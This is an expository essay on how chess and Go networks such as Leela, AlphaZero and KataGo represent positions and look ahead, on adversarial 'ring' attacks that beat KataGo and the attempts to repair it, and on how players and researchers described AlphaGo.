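Researchers can test whether the network uses particular information by intervening on it. They change some activations partway through, let the remaining layers run, and record how the move probabilities change. They may set a value to zero, swap in the value from a slightly different position (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). If the right move becomes much less likely, the network was relying on what they changed. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives because it tests for a cause rather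 than a correlation. It can still mislead, since a change may put the network into a state that no real position would produce. A good experiment therefore also makes comparable changes elsewhere in the network and checks that they matter less.

### Tracking the board from a list of moves

AlphaZero's network receives the current board as input, while a language model trained on game records receives only the list of moves. In that list, where a piece now stands may depend on a capture 30 moves earlier.

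Othello-GPT is a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li, Neel Nanda and their colleagues studied models of this kind, and Adam Karvonen studied one trained on chess games. Jenner and colleagues summarise the results as showing that such models can learn to track the current board, although the board never appears in their training data. This is good evidence that a model trained to predict moves learns more than which moves tend to go together. It is not evidence of look-ahead, because a model can represent the current position without representing anything that might happen next.

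### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied when AlphaZero's network comes to represent concepts that chess players use. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps, saved versions along the way, and fitted probes to each of the network's 20 main layers in those versions. The concepts included parts of Stockfish's older, hand-written scoring rules and 116 others, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on a separate set.

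For many concepts, the probes' accuracy was low until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. In the later versions, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had learned something close to these concepts by itself.

The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. The value of the pieces mattered first, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000 training steps. Games between saved versions of the network showed a similar progression. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied these games before seeing the other results and attributed the difference to a better grasp of what pieces are worth.

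One of the concepts involves the future, namely whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probe for it became more accurate all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training the network to match a search indirectly pushes it to anticipate the consequences of moves. But this evidence comes only from a probe. The researchers did not intervene on the board instead because they could not change one concept without changing another. For example, if a queen is pinned in front of its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

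Probes for human concepts can find only human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for others. They ran the full AlphaZero program, including its search, and compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered. For each comparison they looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

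v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the better and the worse line. They kept a vector only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped another 27.1% because AlphaZero's own games did not account for those vectors better than human games did.

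Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles built from the remaining concepts. They matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 puzzles, then studied its continuations and matched it in 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance that makes a later queen sacrifice work, then retreats the bishop.

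The study had four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with players who do so routinely. The study also provides little evidence about look-ahead in a single pass, because the search supplied the lines of play and the network evaluated each position along them separately.

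An intervention suggests that the network uses some of its concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues shifted the network's activations towards vectors for known strategic themes. With a suitable shift, the network solved more puzzles on those themes. The researchers did not report the same test for the newly discovered concepts.

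### Future moves in Leela's network

The most direct evidence of look-ahead comes from another Leela network, an older relative of BT4. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, Jenner and colleagues could examine what it stores on a particular square.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. It keeps the roughly 22,500 that a larger Leela network solves and a smaller one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The larger network sees only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect how likely it is to choose the knight move.

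For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the larger network's output but hardly affected the smaller one's, to target whatever the larger network does beyond simple pattern matching. They patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

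In layer 10, patching the square where the player's *next* move would land lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the present move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

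They also traced how this information reaches the present decision. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each of which has a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the player's next move to the destination of the present one. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

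Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked these heads from carrying information away from the destination of the future move. Blocking the heads for the piece that would make the move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from its destination.

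The individual heads are simpler than this suggests. Monroe and Chalmers found that such heads in a related network hardly change between positions, and keep following a piece's moves even when the piece is no longer on the board. Each head is close to a fixed geometric rule, so any look-ahead has to come from how the network combines the heads.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the player's next move from the activations, given where the present move lands. Its accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. They tested only difficult puzzles that the network solved and that have a single best line. This selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where it landed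 elsewhere.

The squares involved in the opponent's reply were not especially important, which is odd for a system that looks ahead move by move. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious.

### How far it looks, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer puzzles and found traces of the player's second and third moves after the present one (the fifth and seventh moves of the sequence, counting the opponent's replies). A probe could identify the seventh move's destination only poorly, though better than in a network with random weights, and Cruz puts that move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

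The mechanism also depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, especially if the puzzle ended in checkmate. In puzzles that didn't end in checkmate, another head in the same layer was more active. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This looks more like a collection of specialised rules than a general method for calculating moves. But the same head responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came at the start of a line or two moves later, so the network doesn't seem to have learned a separate rule for each distance.

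Cruz tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good moves that the network gave a probability of about a half each. Disturbing the square of one move's follow-up often made the other move more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two continuations. The effects were smaller than with a single line.

### Tracing one decision through BT4

Patching tests one square or head at a time. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues tried to follow a decision through the whole of BT4. They trained simpler layers to imitate the network's own, but with only a few components, called features, active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as one that is active on squares an enemy rook defends along its row. They then removed features one by one and recorded which moves and which later features depended on them.

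In the position they studied most closely, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The queen has the support of a bishop on d3, and Black's rook on f7 can't defend the pawn because a knight stands in the way. BT4 gave the checkmate only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Interventions changed the probability of the checkmate as follows:

| Change | Probability of the checkmating move |
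|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take that pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The first three interventions show that the probability the network gave the checkmate depended on two relevant facts, the bishop's support and the missing defender. The last two show that it also depended on the pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. The pawn's presence cut the move's probability by more than 60 percentage points, although any program that searched a single move ahead would have found the win. Lin and colleagues trace the drop to features related to defence, which made the network favour a cautious move.

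Changing the board can also show that a network responds to the detail that matters. In a game against Stockfish that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Black could trap a white rook by advancing a pawn. Their network gave this move a probability of 37%. When they removed a white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, the probability fell to 4.8%.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of BT4's top two moves across many positions. The overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features, and fell below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. The researchers take this as evidence that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel. But the overlap would also be low if each move triggered its own set of local rules, so the result does not show that the network compares where the moves lead. The method is also limited because the replacement layers are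 imperfect copies, some features have no clear meaning, and the researchers applied it only to BT4.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

BT4's missed checkmate fits a wider pattern. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read off the move it would choose at each layer. They passed each layer's activations to the output stage as though the remaining layers added nothing.

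Played this way, the network was rated 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 just before the final layer, compared with 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, its preference went from queen moves to captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice. This resembles a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb more than a calculation that gradually approaches an answer.

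In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions led to checkmate.

The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The weight in layer 12 that carries information back from that move still affected the probability of the right move. Cutting it lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of cases. So the information had some influence, but not enough to decide the move. This is a stronger warning than the usual one about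 probes, because even an intervention that showed the information had an effect did not predict what the network would play.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safety in the late layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its score on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general bias toward attack, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from restoring answers the network had already found.

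The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data. The search gave the right move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. The network had learned to prefer cautious moves, which presumably helps in ordinary games, but in these puzzles that preference was wrong.

### Look-ahead without a general search

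These experiments show that a network can choose a move in one pass and still use information about later moves. So a network can be a "next-move predictor" in the output sense without being one in the mechanism sense. The same is true of a network that is a next-move predictor in the training sense, if the recorded moves it learned to match came from a search, as they did for Leela's network.

It is not yet known whether the same is true of networks that copy people. The interventions on future moves all used networks trained on the results of search, and that training strongly favors anticipating consequences. They are therefore not direct evidence about AlphaGo's first policy network, which learned from human games. They also don't show how often Leela's network looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the researchers chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely.

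Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap, since a rule that applies after a certain kind of capture can still carry information about a future move. The experiments have not found a procedure as general as a tree search. A tree search can also spend longer on a hard position, whereas Leela's network passes every position through the same 15 layers.

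## Where superhuman programs lose

AlphaGo had already won the match when it lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016. It was playing Black and held a large area in the centre. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones there. Google put the odds of that move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

Because the opponent's wedge had such a low prior, the search would have spent few simulations on it beforehand, and AlphaGo probably chose its earlier moves with little regard for it. The low prior does not explain AlphaGo's reply, because once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could devote its whole search to answering it. In messages posted during the game, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79, its immediate answer. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Professionals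 who studied the game later concluded that the wedge should have failed against the best reply. AlphaGo therefore seems to have lost more because it misjudged the positions after the wedge than because it failed to foresee the move.

AlphaGo then played several moves that clearly lost points, and resigned after move 180. A program that maximises its chance of winning scores a one-point loss the same as a fifty-point loss. Once every line of play looks lost, a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it may score as well as any sensible move.

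One defeat could not show whether Lee had found an accident or a weakness that an opponent could exploit again and again.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The adversary started with random weights and learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, since imitating KataGo served no purpose, and when its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to see its weights.

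A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the adversary first played an early version. It moved on to later versions as it began to win, and finally played the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. KataGo without search would pass while a few enemy stones remained in its territory. People would agree that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules that KataGo used, they cancelled the territory. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. A small search or a rule against early passing stopped this attack, so it is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength.

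The researchers then added that rule and trained a new adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. Its results against the original KataGo, without the added rule, were as follows:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

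The adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo is already far stronger than any person at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

### The ring

The adversary begins with a small, weak group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, the empty points next to it, one by one. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the weak stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

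More search helps, but only to a point. For each of ten games KataGo had lost, a strong player on the team identified the last position from which it could still have won. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But an adversary trained against deeper searches set its traps further ahead, and in five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, even a billion visits produced a losing move. These results would be expected if the network misjudges the ring until very late. A tree search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so looking further ahead corrects the error only when the search gets close to the capture.

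The adversary is otherwise a weak player. In more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu, and one of the researchers, a beginner, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would beat the beginner. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle, because under Elo the higher-rated player is always the favourite.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, when each used 100,000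 search visits per move.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should never beat either program. People have also beaten ELF OpenGo and two other strong programs, FineArt and Sai, by adapting the attack to each one.

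### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings in them. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. A network from May 2023 won all 50 test games with 32 visits a move. After the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits a move.

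*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so KataGo faced a new attack each time. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional layers might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups.

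| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games lost to the strongest ring attack tested | Adversary's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
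| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so large because the transformer was trained only briefly, while its adversary started from an already trained adversary. The transformer still won two of three games against professionals. Its losses to the adversary rule out convolutional layers as the sole cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that tries to exploit the ring.

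After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defences also weakened KataGo, which lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from, a gap of about 115 rating points.

One adversary exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in positions where recapturing would have repeated an earlier board, which the rules forbid. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper searches. All these results concern networks from May 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how easily an opponent could beat the current KataGo this way.

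### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, beat KataGo by quite different means, winning two of three games in Seoul in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap in all three, which means that he played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

Even with a two-stone handicap, Shin resigned the first game against KataGo, as 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) reported. He won the second by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that this was the first time anyone had beaten KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap. The margin in the deciding game was 11.5 points.

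The time rules also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). AlphaGo, by contrast, kept searching during Lee's turns. There is only weak evidence about KataGo's hardware. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, which is labelled as machine-written, mentions four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model sold for home computers.

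Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin started the last game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate evidently does not apply to a person playing against KataGo, since Shin lost the first game with the same handicap.

Both of Shin's winning margins were smaller than the head start. KataGo made up 12.5 to 14 points in the second game and 5.5 to 7 in the third, depending on the value used for the head start. A player who is ahead often gives up points for safety, so Shin would not necessarily have lost even games by those amounts. But the scores give no reason to think Shin would have won without the handicap. The ratings quoted earlier for KataGo at 4,096 visits and for the strongest human on record predict about one human win in 1,300 even games.

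Neither PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* nor 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) mentions the handicap in its headline. The Korean headline calls Shin the first human to break through KataGo's "wall", although the summary beneath it mentions the two stones. 观察者网 says the match was not on equal terms. It also cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo's view that the wins were a real achievement, because KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals.

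Shin won by avoiding fights and holding on to secure territory. According to 羊城晚报, fighting KataGo is so hard for a professional because when it leaves one of its groups unsettled and plays elsewhere, the opponent assumes that it already has an answer. That assumption is sensible in ordinary play but wrong in the ring games, where KataGo leaves a group in real danger and has no answer. An amateur who knew this could give a version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and win, while the world's best player, playing normal Go, needed a two-stone handicap against it and still lost a game.

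### A missing concept, or a worst case?

One explanation of the ring games is that these networks match patterns and lack the concept that connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they make. Every beginner has this concept and can use it to count a ring's liberties. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* supports this view. The attacks that beat the repaired programs differed mainly in details such as the size of the group inside the ring. People found all the variants about equally easy to answer, but a program that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

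This explanation concerns how the network evaluates positions. KataGo still looked ahead in the games it lost, searching thousands or millions of continuations. A program can therefore rely on a faulty association in its evaluations without being a next-move predictor in the mechanism sense.

The other explanation is that average strength and worst-case strength are separate quantities for any player. Let w(o) be a player's expected score against opponent o, and q(o) the share of games played against that opponent. Then

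average strength = Σ_o q(o) · w(o)

worst-case strength = min_o w(o)

Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against one adversary, which it meets once in 10,000 games. Its average win rate is 99.89%, so the weakness is almost invisible in its results, even though its worst case is 3%. Match records and ratings mostly measure the average, and self-play improves the average against opponents that resemble the program, so neither gives much information about the worst case.

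People may have weaknesses just as bad that nobody has been able to search for. An adversary can play a frozen copy of KataGo as many times as its makers' computing resources allow, and the same trap works every time. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would be on guard in the next game. So some of the difference between people and programs may come from learning between games rather than from better concepts. Human perception also has exploitable flaws. Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes to images, of the kind that fool image classifiers, also influence human viewers.

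These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If worst cases are merely hard to find and hard to handle, many of a program's failures should come in positions that people would also misplay. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* calls a program "human-robust" if an ordinary skilled player, without hindsight, could never reliably do much better by taking over some of its decisions. None of the repaired programs met this standard, because an amateur can defend against the ring virtually every time. This favours the missing-concept explanation, at least for rings. But the comparison is one-sided until someone searches as hard for simple traps that catch professionals and not programs. One could train an adversary against a network that imitates professionals, then try its tricks on real professionals.

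Another test is whether a repair carries over to new cases. A player who understands why a ring is in danger should cope with rings of any size, even ones much larger than those seen in training, while a player who has only memorised dangerous shapes should fail again once the shape changes enough. Repairs so far have carried over poorly, which again suggests a missing concept. If training on a larger and more varied set of attacks eventually stopped ring attacks from working, the weakness would look more like a gap in the training games. The researchers think this may be possible, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

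*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares KataGo's activations on two boards that differ by one stone, which determines whether the ring is closed. The activations are similar up to layer 25, but a few channels diverge sharply in layer 26. Training against the ring attack changed the same channels in a similar way. Researchers could change only those activations and test whether KataGo then defends rings of every size. If it did, the network would already contain most of what it needs but use it wrongly. If the change worked only for shapes close to those in its training, the network would probably have no general representation of a ring to correct.

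## How players and researchers described the winning programs

Fan Hui, the first professional to lose to AlphaGo, expected to win their match in October 2015 because his opponent was "just a program". He was right that it was just a program, but he lost all five games. He recalls his expectation in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*.

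Other people also had to reconcile a modest description of AlphaGo with its results. The players mostly changed what they said about the program. Some of its builders kept calling it simple and saw no conflict between that and its strength. Some outside researchers accepted the result but thought the press had overstated its significance.

### Players who changed their minds

Lee Sedol had looked at AlphaGo's games against Fan and judged the program weaker than himself. He predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, because he doubted it could catch up in a few months. He may well have been right about the version that beat Fan, but DeepMind improved the program considerably before the Seoul match.

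Lee says in the film that he had thought AlphaGo "was based on probability calculation". After move 37 in the second game, he concluded, in the translation Dean gives, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Lee's first description was still true after the move, since probability estimates had guided the search that chose it. But Lee no longer assumed that a machine working this way could not be creative.

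Whether he was right to do so depends on what "creative" means. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a creative move must also be effective. A program can meet this standard however it chooses its moves. Someone who thinks creativity also requires intention or understanding would need evidence beyond the game record.

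Fan changed his description of AlphaGo more than once. After his defeat he told *Nature*, in an account republished by *Scientific American*, that losing had been very hard and that, if no one had told him he was playing a program, he might have taken it for "a little strange, but a very strong player, a real person". Two months later he watched move 37 and at first thought it odd, but then called it "not a human move" and, repeatedly, beautiful, according to a Wired article quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016).

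In the Google exhibit, Fan credits the move to a program that "learns the game for itself", free of human tradition and teaching. This describes AlphaGo Zero better than the version that played Lee, which used networks trained to copy human players. Fan had been advising DeepMind since before the Seoul match, so he knew the program well but was not an independent witness.

Other professionals learned to read AlphaGo's moves differently, and knowing how the program worked could raise their opinion of a move. In the second game against Lee, move 167 looked like a mistake. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be "a declaration of victory", because the program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin.

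Ke Jie had put his chance of beating AlphaGo at 60 to 70%, according to 吳 (2026) in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*. He lost all three games in May 2017, wept near the end of the last one, and spoke of an absolute gap between himself and the machine.

Some journalists went further than the players. In a passage quoted in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017), Wired wrote that move 37 showed AlphaGo was not just "cranking through a brute-force predictive algorithm". Wired added that the program understood the game, or at least imitated understanding so well that the two couldn't be told apart. But prediction and search produced the move, so it can't show that AlphaGo had anything else. It is better evidence that prediction and search can do more than the word "just" implies.

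### "A very, very simple program"

In the documentary, one of DeepMind's engineers says that "for us, AlphaGo is obviously just some computer program", then calls it "really a very, very simple program" and says it is nowhere near "full AI". The engineer had noticed commentators unconsciously calling AlphaGo "he" and "she", and was warning against treating it as a person, not commenting on how well it played Go.

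The team also used grander language. Another member says in the same film that AlphaGo went beyond its human guide with move 37 and came up with something "new and creative and different". Before the match, a team member warned that the program could become "completely delusional" about whether a group of stones was alive.

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, basically agrees that AlphaGo is a simple program, because its builders assembled it from fairly standard pieces that most students in the class already know. In the same essay, Dean calls its ability superhuman. The two judgments are compatible because a few pages of text can describe the algorithm, but training then sets millions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. One of AlphaGo's creators said in 2016 that although they had programmed the machine to play, "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

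The philosopher Daniel Dennett combined these judgments in the phrase "competence without comprehension". He applied it to natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without understanding anything, and to computers, which do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with a similar-looking church by the architect Antoni Gaudí. Gaudí had plans and reasons for his design, while the termites don't know what they are building.

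Applied to AlphaGo, Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" means that the program's strength, though real, does not by itself prove that it understood Go. It may still have understood something about the game. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of simpler competences, so a system with enough of them may comprehend to some extent. On this view, AlphaZero's network might comprehend chess a little, since it came to represent ideas such as king safety.

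### What LeCun said, and other doubts

Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee, Brundage (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that experts in AI and Go generally agreed that the program's win over Fan was already a significant milestone. They disagreed mostly about what it implied for the rest of AI.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, rejected a claim on the technology site Slashdot that true AI required no more big breakthroughs, calling it "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He is often quoted as saying that AlphaGo was "not true artificial intelligence", but in Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*, that phrase appears only in the outlet's own summary, not in the post it quotes.

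LeCun's reason was that people and animals learn mostly without supervision, from data that nobody has labelled with right answers. If intelligence were a cake, he wrote, unsupervised learning would be the cake, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, which were the two methods behind AlphaGo, but not the cake. LeCun implied that AlphaGo fell short of true AI, but he was writing about how much work remained and did not dispute how well AlphaGo played.

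*If Anyone Builds It* gives a different reason for the remark, that AlphaGo relied on supervised learning, in its case by copying human games. That reason is closer to another of LeCun's posts, from 12 March 2016, which Netimperative's *Battle of the brains* (2016) reproduces. LeCun congratulated DeepMind and asked whether it could do the same "purely through reinforcement learning", without first training on games between people. Netimperative took this to suggest that AlphaGo had mostly copied human moves. The post can also be read as a plain research question, though LeCun's employer was developing a rival Go program.

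Nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed that a program doesn't need human games to become superhuman at Go. Meyer (2017) wrote in Fortune that AlphaGo Zero might be as much of a breakthrough as the original AlphaGo because it could point to algorithms with skills that people lack.

AlphaGo Zero left a narrower doubt, because it could not show that the 2016 program would have beaten Lee without human games. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that someone could still say in 2016 that AlphaGo had won by applying human-level skills more consistently than people do. That was a reasonable hypothesis at the time, since a program that copies human players but avoids their scattered errors can beat them.

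Like AlphaGo, Lee learned from other people's games before he found moves of his own. He entered a Go school in Seoul at eight, and the documentary describes classes from nine in the morning until nine at night, seven days a week.

LeCun also endorsed a post by John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford called mastering Go "a great accomplishment" but "quite far from everything". Researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go, so Langford wondered whether AlphaGo's method would carry over to board games where tree search was less effective. He also criticised DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing programs, which did poorly on about a quarter of the games. He suspected that they explored only by making small random changes to what they already did. A program that explores this way can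 miss a reward that requires a long series of unfamiliar actions.

AlphaZero later settled the question about board games by winning at chess and shogi. Langford's wider point, that learning in less convenient settings needed other advances, did not depend on the answer. *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI*, a 2016 guest post in IEEE Spectrum, similarly granted that AlphaGo had solved a hard computational problem. It said this approach would not lead to general AI, which would have to develop its own internal meanings for what it encounters in the world.

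The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in a January 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. DeepMind had described its newer programs as starting from a blank slate, but Marcus replied that their designers had built in a good deal, above all the tree search. He was right about the design, and his point undermines the claim that the programs' ability came entirely from learning. It does not make the programs any weaker, and MuZero's search later worked without the rules of the game, which had been one of the built-in parts.

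### Deep Blue and the airplane

People had already had much the same argument about chess. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. The New York Times then collected opinions in an article that is still available as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who studied human problem-solving, said that Deep Blue was thinking. As well as calculating at great speed, it recognised useless lines and discarded them, as human players do. The philosopher John Searle called it "a hunk of junk". He argued that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and that human intelligence requires consciousness, which Deep Blue lacked. But every position in Go also has a best move, and the existence of a best move doesn't make a game easy to play.

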